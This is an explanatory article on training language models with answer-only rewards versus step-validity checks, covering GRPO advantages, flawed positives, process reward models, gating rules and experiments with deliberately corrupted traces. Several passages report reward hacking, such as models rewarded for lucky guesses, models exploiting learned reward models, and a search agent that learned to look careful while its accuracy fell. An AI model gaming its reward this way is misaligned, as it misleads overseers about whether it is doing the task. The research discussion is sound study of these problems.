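# Requiring both a correct answer and valid reasoning steps when training language models

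## Answers, steps and the choice of what to train on

A language model working on a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Researchers call this reasoning a trace and divide it into steps, such as lines of algebra, case distinctions or claims about a figure. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and a trace is valid if all its steps are. Human-written solutions are expensive, so developers now routinely train models on model-written traces and need a rule for choosing which ones to use.

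The simplest rule, answer-only selection, depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A stricter rule also requires the steps to pass a check, and researchers disagree on whether the extra requirement is worthwhile.

### Two training routes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the loop that answer-only self-training methods build on in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. They discarded the rationales that ended in wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the new model to write the next batch. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, collected a rationale that led to that answer, and trained on the rationale with the hint removed. The trained model reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA,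 a multiple-choice test with five options per question, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues state that their loop assumes rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that lead to wrong ones. This is hard to dispute on average, but it can fail for any single trace, since a blind guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five. They ran into such exceptions immediately. When they sampled with more randomness to get more data, they got more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working degenerated until the model stopped improving. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning where chance success is common.

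The general method is rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning. A developer samples many traces per problem, keeps those that pass a test, and trains the model to reproduce them. In answer-only selection, the test is whether the final answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning is the other route, and most of the work on step checks uses one algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the current model writes a group of traces (64 in the original experiments). Each trace receives a reward, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

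A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the trace's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The training update makes the trace's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A trace's effect on training therefore depends on whether it did better or worse than the other attempts at the same problem. If all attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

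With an outcome reward, r depends only on the final answer, for instance 1 if it is correct and −1 if not. Rejection sampling and GRPO are then closely related. Zelikman and colleagues showed that their filter approximates a policy-gradient method, as GRPO is, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But *DeepSeekMath* notes that rejection sampling reinforces all correct traces equally and never penalises wrong ones, whereas GRPO does both, by varying amounts.

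*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by s gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. In a group of eight traces, each correct trace has an advantage of 1 if four are correct, but about 2.65 if only one is. The algorithm therefore pushes hardest towards a lone success on a difficult problem, where it would also be most useful to know whether the model succeeded by luck.

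### Right answers from wrong steps

Answer and steps can each be good or bad, which gives four cases.

| | All steps valid | At least one step invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Valid correct trace | Flawed positive |
| **Answer wrong** | Rare: a slip in copying out the answer, a faulty reference answer | Ordinary failure |

Answer-only selection distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. The dispute is about the top right cell, which *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Let a trace consist of steps x₁ to xₙ and end in the predicted answer â, and let a be the reference answer. The trace is a flawed positive if â = a and, for some t from 1 to n, step xₜ is logically invalid. Other authors call this a false positive or a spurious success.

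A very short example, which Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use as an illustration, is the fraction 16/64:

1. The digit 6 appears in the numerator and in the denominator.
2. Cancel the two 6s. This leaves 1/4.

The answer is correct, since 16 goes into 64 four times, but no rule of arithmetic permits the second step. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 in the same way gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. An outcome reward gives the 16/64 trace the same score as a trace that divides top and bottom by 16.

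Not every flawed positive is as bad as this. Mang and colleagues sorted the ones they found into six types, which vary widely in severity. In mild cases, a trace divides by x without first ruling out x = 0, in a problem where x turns out to be 2, or gets the sign of a number wrong when the question asks only for its absolute value. Other traces test three small cases and declare a rule for all n, or assume without proof that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. The most severe cases are what they call miracle steps, where a derivation makes no progress and the correct value then appears without justification. A checker that labels all of these "invalid" without telling them apart will treat a missing side condition like a guess.

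How much do such traces distort training? Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, offer a simple model. Let α be the probability that the model produces a valid trace, and let ε be the probability that an invalid trace reaches the correct answer anyway. If valid traces always succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α) = (1 − ε)α + ε

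With α at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the expected reward is 0.6, and one correct answer in six is a flawed positive. Ye and colleagues use the formula to show that outcome rewards also reward lucky guesses. But as long as ε is below 1, reward still rises with α, so answer-only training does favour valid reasoning. Reward rises with ε too, and when α is small, increasing ε raises reward more than increasing α by the same amount. A model that rarely reasons validly therefore has more to gain from becoming a better guesser. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two quantities training changes.

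### Validity, faithfulness and readability

Validity is easy to confuse with faithfulness. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and a valid trace as one whose steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes, whereas they can check validity just by reading the trace.

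A reasoning trace can be faithful or valid without being both. If a model got 1/4 by cancelling digits, a trace that shows the cancelling is faithful but invalid. If the model had memorised the answer and then wrote out a textbook division by 16, the trace is valid but unfaithful. Step checkers examine only the text, so rewarding a model for passing them rewards validity. This may also make traces more faithful, but that needs separate evidence. The literature is not always careful about the distinction. Ye and colleagues, for example, group faithfulness, validity and interpretability together as reasoning quality.

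Fluent text can persuade readers without being sound. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's rationales to human-written ones. The researchers did not interpret this as human-level reasoning and attributed it to the difficulty of collecting good explanations from people. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, also separates coherence from validity. If a step adds 42 to 16 and nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from, the trace is incoherent, even if the number could eventually be deduced.

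### Traces that correct themselves

The definitions so far suit a short solution written from start to finish, but recent reasoning models write long traces in which they try an approach, find a mistake and go back. Suppose a trace contains "1 + 1 = 3", followed by "wait, 1 + 1 = 2", and ends in the correct answer. Most mathematicians would call the trace scratch work, but the definition, read literally, makes it a flawed positive because one step is false.

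Researchers treat this case in opposite ways. Mang and colleagues tell their judge model to exempt self-corrected errors, and their instructions use almost exactly this example. Ding and colleagues ask their judge for the earliest paragraph that contains an error. They argue that a correct answer that depends heavily on long self-correction can itself be regarded as a kind of flawed positive, tolerable early in training but less desirable once the model can solve the problem directly. The two groups' rates of flawed positives are therefore not directly comparable.

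Many of the field's tools use the stricter convention. ProcessBench, a common test of step checkers, requires the checker to find the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects existing checkers, using two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that were corrected in later steps. The best of three checkers correctly judged 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-correcting ones. The worst correctly judged 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the self-correcting ones.

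They address this with two labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right ("error cessation"). *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes judging the state of the argument instead of the sequence of steps. Later steps can modify or delete earlier claims, and only the claims that remain have to be sound. This is closer to how people read a proof with crossed-out lines, but it makes checking harder because the checker has to work out which claims the trace has withdrawn.

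### Who checks, and what the check changes

People can check the reasoning steps. PRM800K, a large public dataset, contains human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. People are too slow to check solutions during training, so their labels mostly serve to train or test automatic checkers.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, with steps often separated by line breaks. To avoid the cost of human labels, developers commonly sample several continuations from a step and mark the step as good if any of them reaches the correct answer. This measures whether the step is useful, not whether it is valid. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong step can pass because the continuation later corrects it.

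A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with instructions to look for errors, sometimes with a marking scheme for the problem. A program can be a proof checker, a calculator that verifies each line of arithmetic, or a script that replays an agent's tool calls. Nwadike and colleagues recommend these mechanical checks wherever they exist and treat rubric-based judging as weaker evidence. However, most mathematical traces are in ordinary prose, which a program cannot check directly.

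A verdict on the steps can be used at several points in training, three of which change the reward. A hard gate gives flawed positives, which have a correct answer but fail the step check, no more reward than a wrong answer. An answer-gated bonus leaves their basic reward in place and adds extra reward for good steps, but only when the answer is correct. A soft penalty gives flawed positives a reward between those for a valid correct trace and a wrong one. The table applies each rule to an invented group of eight traces: two valid and correct, two flawed positives and four wrong. The rewards are example values for each rule, and the advantages are calculated from them with the GRPO formula.

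| Rule | Reward: valid / flawed / wrong | Advantage: valid | Advantage: flawed | Advantage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 / 1 / −1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Answer-gated bonus | 1.5 / 1 / −1 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| Soft penalty | 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Hard gate | 1 / −1 / −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

In this group, only the hard gate pushes the model away from the flawed positives. The soft penalty still gives them a slightly positive advantage, but with more valid traces and fewer wrong ones, the group mean would rise above 0 and the same reward would give them a negative advantage. An all-or-nothing bonus can also be equivalent to a soft penalty, because GRPO removes the zero point and scale of the rewards. For example, a bonus of 0.5 produces the same advantages as a soft penalty that gives flawed positives a reward of 0.6. The bonus does differ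 from the penalty when it varies with the number or quality of good steps.

The remaining options don't change the reward, only which traces the model learns from. Ye and colleagues sample more traces than they need, rank the correct ones by their step scores and drop the lowest before the GRPO update. For fine-tuning, a step filter removes traces from the dataset that have correct answers but whose steps fail the check.

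These designs reflect three views. One is that a correct answer is enough, because training on enough problems will by itself favour sound reasoning. Another is that an invalid step should cancel the reward, since any reward would reinforce reasoning that will fail on other problems. The intermediate view is that a correct answer with flawed reasoning contains something worth learning but should count for less than a valid trace, through a smaller reward or a lower rank.

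The disagreement over whether to check steps as well as answers rests on two factual questions. The first is how much answer-only training reduces flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues estimate that in three models they examined, 20% to 40% of traces with correct answers contained flawed reasoning, but the case for a step check depends on whether that share falls as training goes on. The second is how far a step checker can be trusted, since it will sometimes reject valid steps, and a model in training may learn to satisfy it without reasoning any better.

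## The view that a correct answer is enough

The published recipes for two well-known reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, base the reward mainly on the final answer and give no step-level feedback (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*). Three arguments support this practice. First, rewarding correct answers may favour valid reasoning traces even without step checks. Second, accuracy may not require valid traces at all. Third, answer matching takes little compute, keeps more data and involves no learned checker that a model could exploit.

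### Answer rewards already favour valid traces

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the first argument into a theorem about GRPO. Let α again be the share of traces that are valid, and ε the chance that an invalid trace reaches the correct answer. Let v be the chance that a valid trace reaches it. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward in a large group is

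m = αv + (1 − α)ε

A valid trace earns v on average and an invalid one earns ε. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation s gives the average advantage of each kind:

valid traces: (1 − α)(v − ε) / s

invalid traces: −α(v − ε) / s

Whenever v is larger than ε, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so on average GRPO reinforces valid traces and discourages invalid ones, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

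In the previous section's example, α = 0.5, ε = 0.2, v = 1 and the mean reward is 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.49, so every correct trace has an advantage of +0.82 and every wrong trace has an advantage of −1.22. Valid traces are always correct in this example, so they have an average advantage of +0.82. Invalid traces are correct one time in five, which gives them an average advantage of −0.82.

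The theorem depends on three assumptions. The main one is that v exceeds ε, which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior and attribute to what a model learns in pretraining. They also assume that the rewards in a group are not all the same, and that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

The main assumption, that v is greater than ε, is easy to satisfy. A trace whose steps are all valid will rarely end in a wrong answer, so v is close to 1 almost by definition. The size of the gap matters more. If ε rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the example because the answer is easy to guess, the average advantage of valid traces falls from 0.82 to 0.33.

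Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of valid traces rises with every update. This conclusion is less secure than the algebra before it. It holds if each trace's probability changes in proportion to its own advantage, but all traces come from the same network, so an update that makes one trace more likely also changes the probability of others. The theorem also covers only the training problems. Wen and colleagues say that it gives no guarantee for new problems, for which they rely on experiments.

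The same premise supports rejection sampling. Discarding wrong answers multiplies the odds that a trace is valid by v/ε. In the example, this raises the odds from even to 5 to 1. If the model learns to reproduce the remaining traces exactly and nothing else changes, a second round raises the odds to 25 to 1. On this view, checking the steps would only speed up an improvement that repeated selection by answer alone would produce anyway.

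*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) makes a related case for a much simpler model, a single-layer transformer that has to follow a path through a graph. The transformer cannot solve this task without writing intermediate steps. Training on final answers alone leads the model to learn an algorithm that moves through the graph one vertex at a time, but only if the training data contain enough easy examples with short paths. Without them, learning becomes infeasible. The task also leaves little room for lucky shortcuts, which cause the trouble in mathematics.

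The reply to these arguments starts from the same equation, since Ye and colleagues' expected reward, (1 − ε)α + ε, is Wen and colleagues' group mean with v set to 1. Ye and colleagues use it to criticise outcome rewards and Wen and colleagues use it to defend them, but the two arguments are mathematically consistent. The theorem compares the average valid trace with the average invalid one, while Ye and colleagues are concerned with the invalid traces that reach the correct answer. An outcome reward treats all correct traces alike, so in the worked example a flawed positive gets the same +0.82 as a valid trace. Invalid traces have a negative average only because most of them reach a wrong answer.

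A single ε for all invalid traces also doesn't show which of them survive selection. Suppose 50% of the traces are valid, 10% rest on an unproved assumption that happens to be true, and 40% are guesses that are always wrong. Then α is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, as before. The first round of answer-only selection removes all the wrong guesses and leaves five valid traces for every flawed one. After that nothing changes, because every remaining trace reaches the correct answer. GRPO stalls at the same point, because the rewards no longer differ. Answer-only selection therefore removes unreliable mistakes but cannot remove an invalid step that reliably gives the right answer on the training problems, even though that step may well fail on other problems.

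Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own training run. Even when the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time, the median share of correct-answer traces with valid reasoning was only about 0.7. They acknowledge that training can reinforce biases from pretraining that lead to correct answers, and they suspect this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote traces that were hard to read. They also call for new algorithms that reward correct reasoning more directly. So the leading theoretical defence of outcome rewards supports the claim that these rewards encourage valid reasoning, but its proponents do not think outcome rewards are sufficient.

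### Accuracy may not require valid traces

A more radical defence of answer-only training is that it does leave many flawed traces, but the flaws don't matter for accuracy. This is in tension with the theorem, because if valid traces were no better than invalid ones at reaching correct answers, v would equal ε and answer rewards would not favour validity. The evidence for this defence comes mostly from one research group at Arizona State University and its collaborators, who train models on deliberately wrong traces and measure how much accuracy falls.

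In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grid mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the search algorithm A* solving it, and the path A* found. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The log records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with. A program can check a model's own log exactly by replaying it. The log fails if, for example, it enters a wall, finishes with a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

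The researchers trained a second model on the same mazes and paths but swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log described a search through a different maze. They trained a third model to give the path without a log. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on A* logs written in English. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for models trained on loop-free mazes. A path counts as correct if it legally connects start and goal, even if a shorter one exists.

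| Model | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Loop-free, as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| From scratch | Cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loop-free, as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cave-like, with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

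For the models trained from scratch, irrelevant traces were about as useful as correct ones and far better than none. In another pair of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, 89.1% of paths were correct with irrelevant traces, against 56.2% with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that enforcing meaningful traces is unnecessary if the goal is accuracy.

The results for the pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, differ from the others, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five maze types tested, by almost 23 points on the mazes with long corridors. Swapped traces did no better than no trace on four of the five, and on the fifth neither reached 1%. Qwen3-8B was already good at the task without a trace, perhaps because it had seen mazes in pretraining, so this comparison cannot settle the matter either. But starting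 from a pretrained model is closer to how developers train reasoning models, and valid traces clearly helped here.

A further experiment complicates the case against step checks. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Selecting training data by answer alone yields a mixture of valid and flawed traces, which on this evidence could be worse than data that are all valid or all flawed. However, the comparison is only rough, because a swapped trace is much further from a valid one than most flawed traces with correct answers are.

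Valmeekam and colleagues then used GRPO to further train the models they had trained from scratch, rewarding only the path. For the model trained on correct traces in loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct paths with valid traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The models trained on swapped traces also improved, to 99.5% and 98.5% accuracy on their own maze types, but produced no valid traces.

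The result for the random-wall mazes is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' theorem. The share of all attempts with both a correct path and a valid trace, calculated by multiplying accuracy by validity, fell from about 46% to 39%. Yet the theorem's main assumption held at the start. The reported rates imply that a valid trace led to a correct path at least 89% of the time, and an invalid one at most 22%. The weak point is probably the step from average advantage to the share of valid traces, since the network may have improved more easily at solving mazes with invalid traces than with valid ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because a second training run of the same starting model had a listed validity of 58.9% instead of 81.1%, and the GRPO figures come from one run. Still, validity fell at both checkpoints and on all five maze types.

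Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, extended the test to pretrained models answering questions about a text in ordinary language. Each trace gives the type of question and the fact or passage needed to answer it. A typical question asks which other employer someone had while working at a given university, so the trace must identify the relation ("during") and the line in the text with overlapping dates. Rules generate these traces, which makes them easy to check. For the incorrect version, the researchers inserted a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

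The results depend on the dataset and the model. On CoTemp QA, a set of questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces, 60.3% after training on answers alone and 52.9% after training on correct traces. On MARCO, which uses real search queries, it scored 26.3% with correct traces, 20.3% with incorrect traces and 3.4% with answers alone. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, all three versions scored between 94% and 98%, and the one trained on answers alone did best. The order on CoTemp QA was different for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 82.9% with answers alone, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect traces.

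A task on which training on answers alone does as well as training on any trace is a poor test of whether reasoning needs to be valid. Training on incorrect traces also did not always lead a model to produce them. On CoTemp QA, the Qwen model trained on incorrect traces still scored 57% on finding the right fact. One result does bear on the theorem. In the models trained on incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer. This does not prove that there was none, but if v and ε were equal, an outcome reward would not tend to restore valid traces. The gap between them, on which Wen and colleagues rely, may depend on the traces a model has learned from.

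Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of traces. The raters found the correct traces generated by rules easiest to follow and the long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, hardest. Yet training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models tested.

The most detailed evidence comes from Puduppully and colleagues' study of September 2026, which used iGSM, a generator of synthetic school arithmetic word problems. Every quantity in these problems has a name and a definition. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 22. A program checks that a reasoning trace defines each name before using it, computes each quantity from exactly the right inputs, does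 the arithmetic correctly and ends with the requested quantity.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. They compared training with valid traces, no traces, and two kinds of damaged traces. In the swapped version, each problem had a trace from a different problem. In the shuffled version, they shuffled all the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of a trace's sentences as a single block and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

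| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

None of the models trained on damaged traces produced a valid one. Yet shuffling 10% of the sentences did not reduce accuracy, even on the hardest problems. The rise from 58.0% to 60.1% on those problems is noise, since two models trained on valid traces with the same recipe differed by ten points on them. The damage was larger than the 10% label suggests, because shuffling whole sentences scrambled 21% of the tokens. This is good evidence that a trace can be useful without passing a strict check. But most of each trace was still intact, and shuffling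 30% of the sentences reduced accuracy on the hardest problems to 27.8%.

The swapped-trace model scored 82%, below the 87.6% of a model that wrote no trace, so the swapped traces did not help. Its average is also dominated by short problems, which these models can solve without written working. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the training range, it scored close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0, which is a common answer because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. On problems long enough to need a trace, only valid or mostly intact traces helped.

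Another finding from the same study supports the sceptics more strongly. Even the model trained only on valid traces produced flawed positives on problems harder than those in training. They made up 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. A perfect step filter would deliver this training set, and training on it did not guarantee valid traces on harder problems. Doubling the length of training made little difference.

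Of the 750 flawed positives at 23 operations, 366 contained an error visible in the trace alone, usually a symbol the model had never defined. The other 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but almost all used a wrong quantity at some step. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result. For example, one trace added 7 to the number of cells in an owl instead of the number of organs, but both were 0. In 119 of the 384, the model later multiplied the error by 0. In ordinary mathematics, a wrong step is less likely to lead to the correct answer in these ways, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for other tasks.

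The counts also allow a check of the theorem's main assumption. At 23 operations, valid traces led to the correct answer 94% of the time (1,626 of 1,735) and invalid ones 32% of the time (750 of 2,361). Although almost a third of the correct answers came from invalid traces, an outcome reward would have favoured valid traces on average.

Properties of a trace other than validity also affect accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on valid traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question required it. Two such models scored 67% and 69% on the hardest problems, compared with 47% and 58% for the two trained on traces with only the necessary steps. The models copied the style of their training traces. On problems with 15 operations, 99.9% of the traces they produced had no unnecessary steps after training on concise traces, compared with 40% after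 training on exhaustive ones.

Even the concise style was partly a habit from training, where the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers kept a 20-operation problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps belonged to the chain leading to the original question. A trace may therefore look well planned because the training traces were, and it would still pass a step check.

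These experiments refute the strong claim that a model needs valid traces to reach correct answers, but they do not show that validity is worthless for accuracy. Most of the models are small and the tasks synthetic, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to frontier systems. Valid traces did much better than swapped ones on the long iGSM problems and with Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar mazes. The experiments also compare valid traces with thoroughly wrong ones, whereas a developer has to decide whether to keep a trace with, say, one unjustified step out of thirty. Validity also matters if people will read the traces to learn from them or to monitor the model, and the accuracy figures do not measure that benefit.

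### Answer matching is cheap and keeps more data

Checking only the answer is also more practical, regardless of how traces work. A program can compare two answers almost instantly. It needs no labels for individual steps, and correctness usually has an objective standard, which is why *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards. Judging steps requires another model to read the whole trace, possibly more than once. Wen and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model judge each trace three times because its judgments sometimes conflicted. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking method needs more computation than plain GRPO.

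Answer matching also keeps every correct trace, which matters most on difficult problems. Suppose that one of eight traces is correct and valid, but the step checker rejects it by mistake. Under a hard gate, all eight traces then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. An outcome reward would have given the correct trace an advantage of 2.65. The three checkers that Yang and colleagues tested rejected between 2% and 21% of error-free solutions. Even a correct rejection may discard useful training data if the rest of the trace is good. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on traces from successive stages of answer-only training and found that traces from later stages were better training material, including those in which their judge had found errors.

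Rewarding only the correct answer also leaves no learned checker to exploit. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that a neural-network reward model "invites reward hacking", in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Ye and colleagues found that adding PRM scores directly to the outcome reward left all three of their models less accurate on average than plain GRPO did.

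However, a training signal that takes little compute can also be a poor one. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes 100 correct steps and gets the final calculation wrong. The model earns no reward, so the valid work is wasted and training may be slow. Models can also exploit answer matching. Ye and colleagues call rewarding lucky guesses "outcome reward hacking".

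The severity of the problem depends on ε, which developers can partly control. An answer that could be any number is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice option. Wen and colleagues point out that guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where the check is running the code, than in mathematics. Developers can therefore widen the gap between v and ε without a step checker by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess. This does not address invalid steps that reliably lead to the right answer, such as an unproved assumption that happens to be true.

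## The view that invalid steps should cancel the reward

Advocates of a hard gate hold that a model should learn nothing from a lucky answer. Their main argument is that GRPO reinforces the invalid steps too, because, as *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out, it gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Rewarding the 16/64 trace therefore makes the digit cancelling more likely, and that habit gives wrong answers on most other fractions. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about models that answer questions about images, arguing that rewarding correct answers with flawed or fabricated reasoning fosters "false correctness".

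The rule is easy to write as a product. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if the steps pass the check and 0 if not. The hard gate is

R = a × s

The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

R = wa + (1 − w)s

In the sum, a good score on one part can make up for a bad score on the other. In the product it cannot.

The product also changes what a model gains from guessing. In the earlier example with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the expected outcome reward was 0.6. It rises to 0.7 if better guessing raises ε to 0.4. Under a hard gate with a perfect step checker, the expected reward is α, the share of valid traces. It stays at 0.5 however well the model guesses, and rises only if the model produces more valid reasoning. At ε = 0.2, the gate changes the advantage of a flawed positive from +0.82 to −1.00.

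However, uniform credit is also an argument against the gate. When a trace with 29 valid steps and one unjustified step gets a negative advantage, training makes all 30 steps less likely. The case for cancelling the reward is strongest when the whole solution depends on the invalid step, as in reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, and weakest when the step only omits a side condition in an otherwise good argument.

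### Two different rules called gating

Several recent papers describe their rewards as gated, but the term covers different designs. A hard gate gives no credit for a correct answer if the steps fail, whereas an answer-gated bonus rewards good steps only when the answer is correct. The table compares simple versions of both with an equally weighted sum.

| Trace | Hard gate: a × s | Answer-gated bonus: a × (1 + s)/2 | Sum: (a + s)/2 |
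|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, steps pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, steps fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, steps pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, steps fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard gate and the bonus differ only in the second row, and the bonus and the sum differ only in the third. An experiment that compares a product with a sum changes both rows, so it cannot show which change mattered. Few cases would fall in the third row if the checker were perfect, but real checkers often pass persuasive reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

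Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, give a clear example of an answer-gated bonus. They train models on problems with images for which a dataset already contains a worked solution with labelled steps. Their reward is

R = 0.10f + 0.25a + 0.75 × a × m × (1 + 0.15c)

Here f is 1 if the output has the required format, and a is again 1 for a correct answer. The term m is the share of the model's steps whose results match those of the reference solution, in order. The last term, c, is 1 if the result of the final step agrees with the stated answer. A program does the matching, so training needs no learned step checker.

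A well-formatted correct answer with no credited steps earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. With full credit for steps, it earns 0.35 + 0.75 × 1.15 = 1.2125. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however many of its steps match. Since a is a factor in the last term but m is not a factor in the second, credit for steps depends on the answer, but credit for the answer does not depend on the steps.

A good reason not to use this particular check as a hard gate is that, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a valid solution can reach the answer through different intermediate results from the reference. Such a solution loses part of its bonus under their rule, but it would lose the whole reward under a hard gate that required every step to match.

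The researchers' trained models scored 3.6 to 4.4 points higher on average than the starting models, across three sizes and four benchmarks. However, training also included supervised fine-tuning and extra exercises in spotting errors, and the researchers trained no comparison model with an answer-only reward, so the gains are weak evidence that cancelling the reward for invalid steps helps.

### Credit for good steps with a wrong answer

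There is fairly consistent evidence that a wrong answer should not earn credit for its steps, at least when the model produces some correct answers to compare it with. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, as the agent learned to look careful without answering correctly. Training collapsed around step 1,302, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length to rule out truncation as the cause.

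Verma then multiplied the points for behaviour by a function of answer quality, so that wrong answers earned none, and reports that the exploitation stopped. This is one practitioner's account of one agent, but it shows the weakness of adding the two kinds of points together, since points for good behaviour were easier to earn than points for correct answers.

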